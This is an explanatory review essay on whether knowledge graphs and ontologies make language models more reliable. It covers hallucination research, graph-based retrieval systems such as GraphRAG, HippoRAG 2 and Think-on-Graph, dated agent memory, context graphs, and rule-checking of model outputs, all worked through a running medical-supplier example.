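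In May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters that could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, without rules or a knowledge graph. It seemed to support the computer scientist Rich Sutton's 2019 argument that general methods with more computation eventually beat built-in human knowledge. Funding and students went to larger models, and work on hybrids continued mostly in its own workshops. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within weeks users were collecting examples of facts and references it had made up.

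## The case for giving language models explicit knowledge

ChatGPT's invented facts gave knowledge graph researchers a new reason to promote their subject. Pan, Razniewski and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs*, described a shift from using explicit knowledge alone to combining it with parametric knowledge. They expected some projects to use language models to help build knowledge graphs, and others to use graphs to improve and check language models' output.

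In 2024 Microsoft published GraphRAG, a system that organises documents as a graph before a model reads them, and many variants followed. By 2026 the subject had reached working programmers. Latent Space's *Ontologies Are So Back* reported that a 20-minute talk on ontologies by Frank Coyle, who teaches at Berkeley, was among the most watched from the AI Engineer World's Fair. Coyle defined an ontology as "data as graphs", a much looser definition than a set of axioms. He advised engineers to reuse old web vocabularies such as schema.org, because these are already in models' training data. Latent Space also noted that the work of keeping ontologies up to date had held back the Semantic Web.

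Companies became interested when they began to let models carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Im Min-ji (2026), in the South Korean article *The Next Bottleneck for AI Agents Is "Context"*, wrote that an agent carrying out business tasks needs the company's definitions of terms such as "customer" and "contract", and its rules for when an order needs approval. The article also publicised a conference on the topic, and much other news of adoption is similarly tied to events. Albertson (2026), in *McKinsey connects enterprise data using a knowledge graph for AI*, and Gayton (2026), in *Neo4j makes knowledge graphs shared context for AI agents*, reported from events held by Neo4j, which sells graph databases. Such reports show that large firms are buying graphs, but they don't measure whether the graphs make answers more accurate.

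Vendors also promise more than the researchers do. Graphwise offers tools for "hallucination-free AI applications" on its home page, *Automate Knowledge. Trust your AI*. The joint statement from the Crete summit, known as Olympia, claims less, although its signatories also have interests at stake. Jeff Pan, the lead author of the 2023 paper, spoke there and now works for Huawei, which backed the summit.

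### The argument in five steps

No single author sets out the whole case in this order, but its supporters' reasons fit together roughly as follows:

1. What a model stores in its weights is uneven, and people cannot easily inspect, date or correct it.
2. Much of what an organisation needs to know is private, or newer than the model's training data.
3. Many questions turn on relations scattered over several sources.
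4. A graph keeps relations explicit, with a stable identity for each thing and a time and source for each fact.
5. A model with a graph is therefore more reliable than a model alone.

As evidence that models' knowledge is uneven, Pan and colleagues cited experiments in which models did far worse on random facts from Wikidata than on facts about popular subjects. When researchers asked several models for people's years of birth and death, none got a single year right. Those models are now very old. Graph builders set themselves a much higher standard. The builders of YAGO, a public graph, reported accuracy above 95%, and Google kept a partly automatic graph called Knowledge Vault out of production, in part because its accuracy fell short of 99%.

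Ora Lassila, who co-wrote the 2001 article on the Semantic Web, cares more about control. In a 2026 interview, *From the Semantic Web to Agentic AI*, he said that users had no say in a model's training data and that he would "much rather see the source of answers be something I can control". He wants people to be able to audit and curate the knowledge behind an answer. Lassila's job at Accenture, a consultancy, is to promote this kind of engineering.

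Yadav, Schindler and colleagues (2026), in *External Knowledge Integration in Large Language Models*, note that in scientific fields, critical details such as pressures, material properties and safety information are often held in confidential data sheets and internal reports. A model may answer questions about these details even without access to them. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model whose training data ends in 2023 will confidently make up answers about 2025.

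Relations are often scattered because different people record them. At the medical supplier, the sales, engineering and purchasing departments might each have recorded one of the facts that link Clinic A to Plant R, while nobody has written down the link itself. Lassila wants a company to put a layer over all such sources, so that two agents don't give different answers because they read different databases. According to Tzitzikas and colleagues, Pan argued in his summit talk that longer prompts won't solve this, because models overlook relevant evidence in them, and that larger models will still be weak on rare facts.

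Tzitzikas and colleagues credit graphs with "stable identity, typed relations, temporal validity, provenance", along with checks against rules and a record of updates. If production of Valve V moved to another plant in March, a graph can keep both locations, each with its dates and source document. A program can then work out which plant made the valve in a pump sold in February.

Supporters disagree about how the graph should make the model more reliable. Pan and his co-authors had in mind a model that writes the answer and a graph that informs and checks the model. Lassila would have the model interpret the user's question and write a query, and the answer would come from the graph. He explicitly excludes retrieval-augmented generation because the model still writes the answer and can get it wrong.

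Lassila also holds a patent on another way to combine the two systems. A user supplies a SPARQL query, and a language model writes out what it has stored on the subject as a small graph for the query to run on. People can then read and edit the facts, but the facts still come from the model's weights, so they are no more likely to be true than if the model had stated them in a sentence. Supporters tend to treat ease of checking and accuracy as one benefit, but an explicit fact is only easier to check, and someone still has to check it.

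### How much of this could plain documents do?

The first two steps are reasons to give a model an outside source, which could be a folder of documents. Anyone at the supplier can read a parts list in a text file, see its date and correct it. Pan and colleagues themselves count text as explicit knowledge.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI*, make the same point more systematically. They want AI agents to pass on what they learn through records that outlast any one model. They propose that each record have five parts, κ = (c, f, C, π, ρ): the content c; its form f, which can be text, a graph, a table or a rule; the conditions C under which it holds; its source and history π; and its status ρ, such as observed or only inferred. A record about the valve might have the content "Plant R makes Valve V", the condition "until March" and a supplier's certificate as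 its source. A careful author can therefore put dates and sources in a document, not only in a graph.

They go on to compare the forms. The ratings are their own judgements and do not come from an experiment.

| Form | Precise queries | Counting and comparing | Tolerance of noise | Freedom from a fixed schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | low | low | high | high |
| Graph with a schema | high | medium | low | low |
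| Graph without a schema | medium | low | medium | high |
| Tables and databases | high | high | low | low |

Gao and colleagues conclude that "no form dominates". They rate a graph with a schema above text for precise questions, but they rate an ordinary database just as high for those questions and higher for counting. A database can also give every product a permanent number and every row a date and a source.

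The graph's remaining advantage is that it can join sources that nobody designed to fit together. Lassila argues that because RDF has a formal semantics, software can merge two RDF graphs with predictable results and no extra engineering. Lassila also argues that a related standard lets a company treat its existing databases as one virtual graph. But the formal semantics can't establish that two departments' names refer to the same product. As with the hospitals' gauze pads, someone has to do that before the merged graph will connect Clinic A to the valve. A capable model that reads both sets of records might make the connection itself when somebody asks.

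The argument for a graph is strongest for organisations that often ask questions spanning several sources, and where things have confusing names. An office that mostly asks what a policy document says could use the documents without a graph.

### Why models make things up

Whether an outside source makes a model reliable depends on why the model was wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

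Their explanation begins with facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A model can learn to spell from many examples, but other people's birthdays don't help it work out Kalai's. During its first stage of training, a model learns to imitate the distribution of its training text, which contains many sentences that state a birthday. It therefore learns the form of such sentences even when it has not learned the date.

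How often this causes errors depends on how many facts appear only once. Let N be the number of training examples, and let s be the share of them whose question appears exactly once with an answer. For facts without a pattern, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question allows and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from being calibrated. Birthdays allow 364 wrong answers. With a hundred million examples and s = 0.2, the bound is 0.2 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, or about 0.18 − δ. Training of this kind tends to make δ small, so such a model should get nearly a fifth of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed altogether. If many birthdays turn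 up only once, many others that people will ask about didn't turn up at all.

The bound applies only to models that have just finished the first stage of training. A later stage could teach a model to say "I don't know", but it often fails to, which the paper attributes to the way developers test models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines mark answers right or wrong and give nothing for admitting ignorance. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance scores zero. The paper suggests telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90% confident, and taking off nine points for a wrong answer. At exactly 90% confidence the expected score is then 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, so answering scores better than "I don't know" only above that level.

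Tests with made-up subjects fit this account. A model can't have learned facts about something that doesn't exist, so any factual description it gives is fabricated. *PhantomBench* (2026) found that models treat made-up concepts much as they treat rare but real ones.

A graph can help directly here. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system would never hallucinate if it looked up answers to a fixed set of questions in a database, did sums with a calculator and otherwise replied "I don't know". A graph with a query language is a more flexible system of that type. But once a language model writes the final answer, the incentive to guess returns whenever the search finds nothing, which is why they say search and retrieval are "not panaceas". If the graph doesn't record what Pump Y contains, a model that has learned always to answer may state that the pump contains Valve V, or that it doesn't.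 The supplier needs either software that passes on "not recorded" or a better-trained model.

Errors in the source material are harder to deal with. A model can repeat a falsehood from its training text, and a graph extracted by software from the same text will probably contain it too. Automatic extraction is now common because it takes so little effort. Gao and colleagues cite ATLAS, a collection of graphs with more than 900 million nodes drawn from over 50 million documents, which no team of editors could review. A falsehood in a graph is at least easy to correct once somebody finds it.

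### Facts that a model has but does not use

Models also fail to recall facts they have stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found that leading models had stored nearly all the Wikipedia facts in their test but often could not recall them. One cause was the direction of the question. For example, a model may be able to say where Oasis played its first show or which band played its first show at the Boardwalk club, but not both. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the question ran in the same direction as the source text, and 74% when it ran the other way. The reversed questions were no harder in multiple-choice tests, so the model had evidently learned the connection.

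A graph does not have this weakness, because a query can leave either end of a triple blank and the same stored fact answers both questions. But when GPT-5 reasoned before it answered, the gap shrank from nine points to two, which leaves little for a graph to improve.

A model's answer can also depend on how a question is worded. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) rephrased questions from four benchmarks, discarded versions that had changed the meaning, and gave the rest to 13 models with random sampling switched off. A model's average accuracy usually changed by five points or less, but for some models, up to 47% of the sets of equivalent questions produced conflicting results.

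Some of this instability matters less because it doesn't involve correct answers. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-3.5's most common result across the rephrasings differed from its original result for 21.8% of questions. But it was right on only 9.1% of the original questions and, by majority, on 6.8% of the rephrased sets, so at most 15.9% of questions can have involved a correct answer before or after rephrasing. The other changes must have been between a wrong answer and declining to answer. The newest OpenAI model in the study was GPT-4.1, and current models may be steadier. Calderon and colleagues, who included newer models, found no significant effect of phrasing, but they compared scores over whole sets of questions, where changes for the better and for the worse cancel out.

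The same query on the same graph always returns the same result, but users can still get inconsistent answers because, in Lassila's design, a model has to turn their words into a query. It might turn "Which clinics have the faulty valve?" and "Who is affected by the Valve V problem?" into two different queries, one of which also counts clinics that have only ordered a pump. This inconsistency would at least be easier to spot, because an engineer can read the two queries side by side.

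*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) examines a different failure, in which a strong association overrides what the question says. For example, when asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking because short distances usually go with walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. On 500 everyday questions like this, error rates ran from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. In another test, models had to choose between two similar scientists when one fact ruled out one of them. Across 2,925 questions, eight combinations of model and reasoning setting failed between 2.5% and 37.2% of the time. In many cases the model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately.

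They also prove that a model will produce a frequent association instead of a rarer, correct one. The proof assumes that the rest of the prompt does not change the relative likelihood of the two, which is close to assuming the result, so the tests are better evidence.

Storing more facts would not by itself correct these errors, since the model already had the facts. A query could help in the scientists example if it made the decisive fact a strict condition. Suppose the description says that the physicist did not formulate special relativity, which rules out Einstein and leaves Fermi. An open-world graph can't confirm that Fermi fits this description just because it lacks a triple linking him to relativity. The panel at the Olympia summit broadly agreed that agents should also store what they know to be false, including failed actions and excluded options. The car wash example is even harder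 because a graph would need a rule that washing a car requires the car, and Cyc's builders spent decades writing rules like that without finishing.

### A layer inside a larger memory

Tzitzikas and colleagues do not say that a graph removes all these faults. They recommend ontologies and knowledge graphs as a "reliability and structure layer" in a system that has other kinds of memory too, and they say outright that a graph is not a complete memory. They write an agent's memory at time t as

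M_t = ⟨W, E, S, P⟩

for working, episodic, semantic and procedural memory. Suppose that an agent is handling the recall of Valve V. Its working memory holds the current exchange with a clinic, and its episodic memory holds the fact that nobody answered when it called Clinic A yesterday. Its procedural memory covers how to issue a recall notice. Only semantic memory, which here says who bought which pump and what is inside it, has to come from the graph. The panel doubted that anyone could keep all four fully consistent with one another, and did not agree on a single best combination of graphs, databases and text search.

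The statement also includes a rule that an agent should stop relying on memory and look for evidence about an item x if its confidence in x is below a threshold τ. This is sensible, but it works only if the agent's confidence matches its accuracy. An overconfident agent would skip the lookup in just those cases where the graph could have corrected it. Kalai and colleagues reproduce measurements of GPT-4 in which the model's confidence closely matched its accuracy after the first stage of training, but less closely after the later one.

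For companies, the signatories reduce the decision to an inequality. An organisation adopts an ontology-based approach when

gain(quality) > cost(build + maintain)

A company can estimate the right-hand side from salaries and software licences. The left-hand side is harder to estimate because, as the signatories also report, the field has no agreed measure of an ontology's quality or business value. The panel discussed what measurable improvement would convince a product team to build such a system within two years. It named medicine, e-science, the environment and decision support for companies as starting points, but gave no figure for the improvement.

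## How a graph is meant to supply context

People who build on language models use "context" for everything in the prompt: the instructions, the conversation so far and whatever the software has fetched. Karki, Pandey and colleagues, in *Agentic AI, Context Engineering and Knowledge Graphs*, describe how choosing and arranging this material has become its own field, context engineering. Supporters of graphs usually use the word more narrowly, to mean the facts around an item that establish which item somebody means and what follows about it. A model can infer almost nothing from the label "Plant R" alone. If it also receives the plant's city, its products and the devices that contain those products, it can work out what might happen if the plant closed.

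### What the relations do

Some relations distinguish things that share a name or link different names for one thing. Capozzi and Helbing (2026), in *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis*, built a graph from seven years of notices in the Swiss commercial gazette, over seven million records in German, French and Italian. Because names in these notices vary in spelling and contain transcription errors, the graph links variant spellings to a "name hub", a node that stands for the normalised name. Two people named Hans Müller would presumably share a hub, so a program would have to use the companies and events linked to each of them to tell them apart.

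Other relations connect facts. The Swiss graph links people to companies only through events, such as a change of board members. Each event node is the published notice, so every connection has a date and a source. A program can find out who else has served at a person's company, even if no notice mentions both people, by going from the first person to an event, to the company, to another event and then to the second person.

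When a graph links an item to a class, the item can inherit what is true of that class. Talisman (2026), in *Ontologies, Context Graphs, and Semantic Layers*, gives an example from SNOMED CT, which treats "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" as one condition and places it under ischaemic heart disease. If a hospital has a rule for patients with ischaemic heart disease, software can apply it to a record that mentions only a heart attack. Most of the systems described below cannot do this, because they use a language model to extract triples from text, and the resulting graph has neither a fixed set of classes nor axioms. The model that writes the answer has to make any such inference.

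### From the plant to the clinic

Suppose the supplier's facts are spread across thousands of ordinary documents, too many for one prompt, and a manager asks, "Which clinics are affected if Plant R closes?" Dense retrieval (search by embeddings) will probably fetch the plant's contract, and perhaps a notice about clinics that close in August. The record that Clinic A bought Pump X mentions neither a plant nor a closure, and it resembles the question no more than any other sales record does. It is relevant only because one document lists Valve V among the pump's parts and another lists Plant R as the valve's manufacturer. *Corpus-Guided Dual-Path Propagation for Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Liu and Wei, 2026) describes this as a general weakness of fetching each passage independently, since evidence in the middle of a chain can look irrelevant until something connects it to the rest.

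*From RAG to Memory* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example, the question "What county is Erik Hort's birthplace a part of?" The three pages that dense retrieval ranked highest were about Hort (an American soccer player), Horton Park in Minnesota, and Hertfordshire. The last two resemble the question's wording but have nothing to do with Hort. The answer was on a page about Montebello, the village in New York State where Hort was born, but that page doesn't mention him.

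In the supplier's graph, three links connect the plant to the clinic:

```
Plant R  <-- made at --  Valve V  <-- contains --  Pump X  <-- bought --  Clinic A
```

A program starts at Plant R and follows each arrow backwards. It looks up what is made at Plant R and finds Valve V, then what contains Valve V and finds Pump X, then who bought Pump X and finds Clinic A. The records it follows do not have to resemble the question. If forty clinics had bought Pump X, the same three steps would return all forty. The program cannot reach Clinic B because nobody has recorded what Pump Y contains.

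However, the graph has no relation called "affected". Its links supply the facts, but an axiom, a person or the model still has to determine whether a clinic counts as affected when it owns a device with a part from the plant. If Clinic A's pump works, the closure may not matter until the valve wears out, and it may not matter at all if a second plant makes the same valve.

### Building the graph from text

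Few organisations already store their knowledge as triples, so most recent systems have a language model extract it from documents. Microsoft's GraphRAG, described in *From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh et al., 2024), first splits the documents into chunks. For each chunk, the model lists the important entities and the relationships between them, with a short description of each. Longer chunks require fewer calls to the model, but it then misses more of what appears early in each chunk.

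One example uses a short text about an invented chipmaker, NeoChip, whose shares have just started trading and which Quantum Systems acquired in 2016. The model is supposed to extract the relationship "Quantum Systems owned NeoChip from 2016 until NeoChip became publicly traded." But nothing in the text shows that Quantum Systems gave up ownership, and a parent company can keep most of the shares when a subsidiary goes public. The extracted relationship is a plausible guess, but in the graph it looks like any other fact.

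*LinearRAG* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a worse example. An extractor may turn "Einstein did not win the Nobel Prize for his theory of relativity" into a triple saying that he did. Some sentences also don't fit into a triple. "Rachel reluctantly agreed to go running with Phoebe" loses either the reluctance or the agreement. Because the extractor handles each passage separately, it can also classify the same kind of thing differently across passages.

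The software then has to decide which names refer to the same thing. Edge and colleagues merge entities only if their names match exactly, so "NeoChip" and "NC" would become two nodes. They consider this harmless because their system summarises clusters, and duplicates usually end up in the same cluster. Duplicates would do more damage to the three-link chain. If the valve is called "Valve V" in the parts list and "V-type valve" in the plant's contract, the graph has two nodes with no link between them, and a program starting from Plant R never reaches the pump.

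HippoRAG 2, a system by Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, takes a looser approach. It adds a synonym link between any two phrases whose embeddings have a similarity above 0.8. For one collection of 11,656 passages, this produced about 1.1 million synonym links, eight times the number of relations the model had extracted. These links can repair a broken chain, but they can also create false chains. The embeddings of "Pump X" and "Pump Y" are probably similar enough to produce a synonym link, which would connect Plant R to Clinic B without any evidence.

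### Summarising clusters

Once Microsoft's GraphRAG has its entities and relationships, it weights each link by how often that relationship turned up. The Leiden algorithm, a standard method for finding groups in networks, then divides the graph into clusters of closely connected entities and divides those into smaller clusters until no further split is possible. At each level, every entity belongs to exactly one cluster.

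A language model writes a report on each cluster, starting with the smallest. For these, it uses the descriptions of the entities and links, taking the best connected first. If a larger cluster's descriptions don't all fit in the prompt, the software replaces some of them with the reports on the smaller clusters inside it.

When a user asks a question, the software shuffles the reports from one level and divides them into batches. The model writes a partial answer from each batch and scores it from 0 to 100 for helpfulness. The software discards the answers that score zero and puts the highest-scoring ones into a new prompt, which the model uses to write the final answer.

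Edge and colleagues designed this for questions about a whole collection, such as "What are the main themes in the dataset?", where no small set of passages contains the answer. The manager's question is different. Plant R might belong to a cluster about production in Rotterdam, and Clinic A to one about hospital customers. A link between the two clusters may not appear in either report, and a report on hundreds of customers is unlikely to mention one clinic's purchase. Errors also become harder to spot at this stage, because a false relationship can become half a sentence in a fluent summary.

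### Spreading out from the question

HippoRAG 2 keeps the original passages and uses the graph only to choose among them. Each passage becomes a node linked to all the phrases extracted from it. Given a question, the software finds the five triples whose embeddings are closest to the question's and uses a language model to remove the irrelevant ones. Up to five phrases from the remaining triples become starting points. All the passages are starting points too, but each has a much smaller weight, equal to its similarity to the question multiplied by 0.05.

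The software then runs personalised PageRank, a variant of the algorithm with which Google originally ranked web pages. Imagine somebody wandering around the graph who, at every step, either follows a random link or jumps back to a starting point. The score of a node is the share of time the wanderer spends there. With HippoRAG 2's setting of 0.5, the two choices are equally likely, so the scores p after each step are

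p_next = 0.5 s + 0.5 W p

where s is the distribution over the starting points and W passes each node's score to its neighbours in equal shares. On the supplier's graph, without the passages and synonym links and with Plant R as the only starting point, the scores develop like this:

| | Plant R | Valve V | Rotterdam | Pump X | Clinic A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After step 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
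| After step 2 | 0.6875 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| In the long run | 0.619 | 0.167 | 0.155 | 0.048 | 0.012 |

In the first step, half of the score returns to Plant R and the other half splits equally between its two neighbours, Valve V and Rotterdam. In the second step, half of the total again returns to Plant R, and the rest moves along the links. From Plant R, 0.125 goes to each neighbour. From Valve V, 0.0625 goes back to Plant R and 0.0625 goes on to Pump X. Rotterdam's 0.125 all goes back to Plant R, its only neighbour. Clinic A first receives a share in the third step. Pump Y and Clinic B stay at zero because no link leads to them.

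The method finds Clinic A without knowing which relations matter, but for the same reason it gives Rotterdam 13 times Clinic A's score. PageRank gives higher scores to nodes near the starting point, and the city is one link away. In the full system, the sales record would also draw on Pump X's score, which helps, though a busy plant with hundreds of other links could still outweigh it. For the question about Hort, HippoRAG 2 retrieved the page about Montebello, but ranked it third, behind Horton Park.

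HippoRAG 2's developers examined 100 questions for which it had missed at least one necessary passage. In half of them, the graph search failed to find every necessary passage even though at least half of the starting phrases were relevant. In 26, the language model's filtering of the triples left no relevant phrase. In one of these, the filter removed all five triples about Bernhard Lichtenberg, a Catholic priest, although all were relevant. The graph lacked any relevant phrase within one link of the starting points in only two of the 100 cases.

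*Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) concludes the opposite about systems of this type, finding that many of their errors now come from extracting entities rather than searching the graph. The developers' count is better evidence for HippoRAG 2 itself, but their test of the graph was lenient because a single relevant phrase nearby was enough to pass.

### Letting the model choose the route

*Think-on-Graph* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses the language model to choose which links to follow. It uses existing public graphs, Freebase and Wikidata, so it does not need to extract anything from text. The model first picks out the entities in the question. Software then fetches all the relations attached to them, and the model keeps up to three that look useful. Software fetches the entities at the other end of those relations, and the model again keeps up to three. The model then checks whether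 it has enough information to answer. If not, the process repeats, up to a limit of three steps.

For the manager's question, the model would start at Plant R, which has the relations "made at" and "located in". It would presumably follow "made at" to Valve V, then "contains" to Pump X, and then "bought" to Clinic A in the third and last step. Unlike PageRank, it can ignore Rotterdam because it uses the names of the relations. An expert can also check the path afterwards and correct a wrong triple. However, the method may need up to 22 calls to the model for one question.

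The limits also cause problems. If the manager asks about all plants in Rotterdam, the chain has four links, but the search stops at Pump X. If forty clinics have bought the pump, the model keeps only three, so it can't give a complete list. A SPARQL query avoids both problems, but someone has to write it correctly.

If the search ends without an answer, the model answers from its parametric knowledge. Sun and colleagues present a milder form of this as an advantage. When the model was asked about the majority party in the country where Canberra is located, the graph had no "majority party" relation. The model found the triple recording Anthony Albanese as prime minister of Australia and supplied his party from memory. This works for a prime minister, although the governing party doesn't always have a majority. It would not work for the contents of Pump Y, which no model could have learned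 from public text. According to *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search* (2025), Think-on-Graph 2.0 addresses such gaps by fetching text passages about the entities during the search.

### Links without relations

Zhuang and colleagues propose a more radical response to extraction errors, which is to leave relations out of the graph. They argue that the model that writes the answer can read the relations in the original sentences, so the graph only needs to record which passages mention the same things. Their system, LinearRAG, uses a small program to recognise names and links each name to the sentences and passages in which it occurs. Building this graph takes far less computation, and because no relations are extracted, the process can't reverse a sentence's meaning, as happened with the sentence about Einstein.

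LinearRAG finds intermediate entities by starting with the entities in the question and spreading to others that share a sentence with them. Each entity passes on its own score multiplied by the sentence's similarity to the question. The similarities in this example are invented. If Plant R starts at 1 and "Valve V is made at Plant R" has a similarity of 0.8, Valve V gets 0.8. "Pump X contains Valve V" has little in common with a question about clinics and closures, so its similarity might be 0.2, and Pump X gets 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The system drops entities that score below a threshold to keep the search from drifting. With a threshold of 0.2, it drops Pump X, one link short of the clinic. A second stage runs personalised PageRank over names and passages and may still find the sales record, but with less information.

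Liu and Wei found that this happens in practice. On a set of medical questions, LinearRAG had failed to retrieve the connecting entity in 82.5% of its wrong answers, compared with 16.1% and 27.4% on two sets of multi-hop questions drawn from Wikipedia. They also describe the reverse error, in which a sentence similar to the question mentions several entities and all of them get a high score, including those irrelevant to the answer. Using similarity to guide the search brings back part of the weakness that the graph was supposed to remove.

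NexusRAG adds links between entities that often share a sentence or have similar embeddings, so the search can move from Valve V to Pump X however the question is worded. These links still don't record how the entities are related. "Clinic A bought Pump X" and "Clinic A returned Pump X" produce the same link, and the model has to infer the difference from the passages.

### Facts with dates

Agents that work for weeks or months need to remember what they have learned, and much of it goes out of date. *Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) introduced a commercial memory service of the same name that stores what an agent has learned as a graph. According to *ElephantBroker* (2026), the graph has three levels: the raw messages, the entities and facts that a model extracts from them, and summaries of clusters. Each fact has four timestamps, which mark the start and end of the period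 in which it was true and of the period in which the system accepted it.

Suppose that production of Valve V moved from Plant R to Plant S on 1 March, and that the supplier learned of it on 10 March:

| Fact | True from | True until | Recorded | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valve V made at Plant R | 2019 | 1 March | 5 January | 10 March |
| Valve V made at Plant S | 1 March | | 10 March | |

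If an agent told a clinic on 5 March that the valve came from Plant R, it was wrong, but it correctly reported the record at the time. With only one pair of dates, nobody could distinguish this from a careless answer. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) points out that closing the old fact instead of overwriting it lets the system resolve the contradiction and keep the history.

The dates help only if later stages use them. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) criticises Zep for ignoring time when it searches, which means it can fetch facts from the wrong period. Zep does, however, attach dates to the facts it passes to the model. *post-graph-rag* (2026), written by the developers of a similar system, tested how much that last step matters. The test kept the graph and questions the same and varied only whether the answering model saw each fact's period of validity. Seeing the dates added 38.4 percentage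 points on questions about the order or timing of events and 16.3 on questions about facts that had changed. This is strong evidence for giving a model the dates, but it doesn't establish that they have to be in a graph, because the test did not include dated notes in plain text.

Extraction also discards the original wording. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) tested Graphiti, the open-source software behind Zep, on 385 difficult memory cases. Graphiti's search returned facts that the model had rewritten instead of the original messages, and it did badly where the exact wording mattered. If a clinic wrote that it "might" return a pump, a stored fact such as (Clinic A, returns, Pump X) omits the uncertainty.

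### Context graphs

In December 2025 the venture capital firm Foundation Capital said that the next trillion-dollar platforms would be "systems of record for decisions", which it called context graphs. Most business software records what happened but not why. Suppose Valve V ran short in June and a manager let Clinic A have a substitute because its only pump had failed. The order system would show that the supplier shipped a different valve. A context graph would add the shortage, the manager's reason and approval, and how well the substitute worked, so that an agent could look up the case during the next shortage.

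Forrester's *We've Been Building The Foundation For 40 Years* objected that the field was not new, since many disciplines had long been building pieces of such a graph. The name is also used for other things. *Context Graphs for Proactive Enterprise Agents* (2026) applies it to a graph of a company's people, projects and other entities in which every change has a timestamp, and Zep's *Context Graph overview* to the memory described above. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, released a product called AWS Context in December 2026. *AWS launches context graph to help AI agents on data* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that it maps how a company's data is linked and gives agents access to business terms, rules and policies. This is close to a semantic layer in the wide sense.

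In the original sense, the decision is the central node. *Context Graph* (2026), which concerns software agents that manage mobile phone networks, links each decision to the measurements or policies that triggered it and to its consequences. *Composable Trust Infrastructure for Manufacturing Knowledge Graphs* (2026) similarly links each factory decision to its evidence, the work orders or alarms it affects, and the action that followed. The factory system also stores its decisions in an ordinary database table, and the phone-network system could run on tables alone. The kind of record is new, but it doesn't depend on a graph database.

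Getting the records is harder than storing them. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) lists the obstacles: people don't write down most decisions, the reasons they do record are often justifications they thought of afterwards, and it is hard to show that a decision caused a result. For example, the manager might write that Clinic A's only pump had failed when the real reason was that the clinic is a large customer. An agent that treats this record as a precedent will learn the stated reason instead of the real one.

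There is some evidence that access to past decisions helps agents. *Decision Context* (2026) compared ways of giving an agent records of earlier work. Retrieving pieces of the records as plain text scored 55%, storing them in a graph scored 70%, and two graph versions with added annotations from a language model scored 82% and 95%. The plain-text version was a weak baseline because it retrieved material only once, for the prompt, while graph storage came with a separate lookup each time the agent used a tool. The 15-point difference therefore isn't due to storage alone. The 95% version also changed how the agent retrieved material, so its lead isn't due to the annotations alone.

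A context graph should also let a program find decisions that a new fact has undermined. If a company chose a supplier because of a delivery estimate and the estimate changes, the program can follow the links from the estimate to the choice, and from there to the budget and approvals that depended on it. *When Facts Change, Which Decisions Break?* (2026) tested whether an agent could repair its plans this way instead of recomputing everything. The results did not support replacing full recomputation in general. The graph came from what the agent had looked at when it first decided, so it may leave out a supplier that the agent had no reason to consider then but that is the best choice after the change.

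## The case for ontologies as rules that outputs must satisfy

A model can ignore or misread the context a graph supplies. Some researchers therefore think an ontology's axioms are its most useful part, because software can test a model's output against these rules. The model generates a query, a fact or an action, and the software accepts it, sends it back for repair or rejects it.

Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, proposed Cyc for this job. They complained, among other things, that ChatGPT told them Romeo kills himself at the end of the play, then said there was no way to know whether he dies during it. They wanted Cyc and a language model to check each other. They would treat a claim from the model as suspect if Cyc could find no argument for it, and a conclusion from Cyc as suspect if nothing like it appeared in human writing.

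Cyc had already done something similar with statistics in a project with the Cleveland Clinic. A program found correlations between mutations and diseases, most of them noise, and Cyc looked for a chain of causes that could explain each one. One chain ran from a mutation through about ten steps to early osteoporosis. It implied that the patient should also have slightly raised vitamin D, which researchers could check in the records.

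Coyle presented a simpler version to programmers in his talk. According to Latent Space, he said agents need "logical guardrails", and one of his slides described "a bounded set of rules around an unbounded loop". The loop is an agent's cycle of calling a tool, reading the result and deciding what to do next. In his demonstration, an ontology helped validate the model's reasoning after each tool call.

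### Encouraging and enforcing

The clearest statement of the principle is *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026), from an October 2026 workshop of CNRS, the French national research organisation. The paper distinguishes encouraging a model to follow a rule from enforcing the rule. Rewards and penalties in training only encourage compliance, because other goals can outweigh them and they don't guarantee that the model will follow the rule on the next input. Enforcing a rule requires a separate layer that checks each output and blocks or repairs any that breaks it.

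By this standard, putting an ontology in a model's prompt only encourages the model to follow it, yet many companies do no more than that. *Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes a commercial platform with more than 650 agents. The platform uses ontologies to write prompts and to choose which tools an agent can see, and some sensitive operations need a person's approval. The paper proposes checking the agents' answers against the same ontologies, but the platform does not do this.

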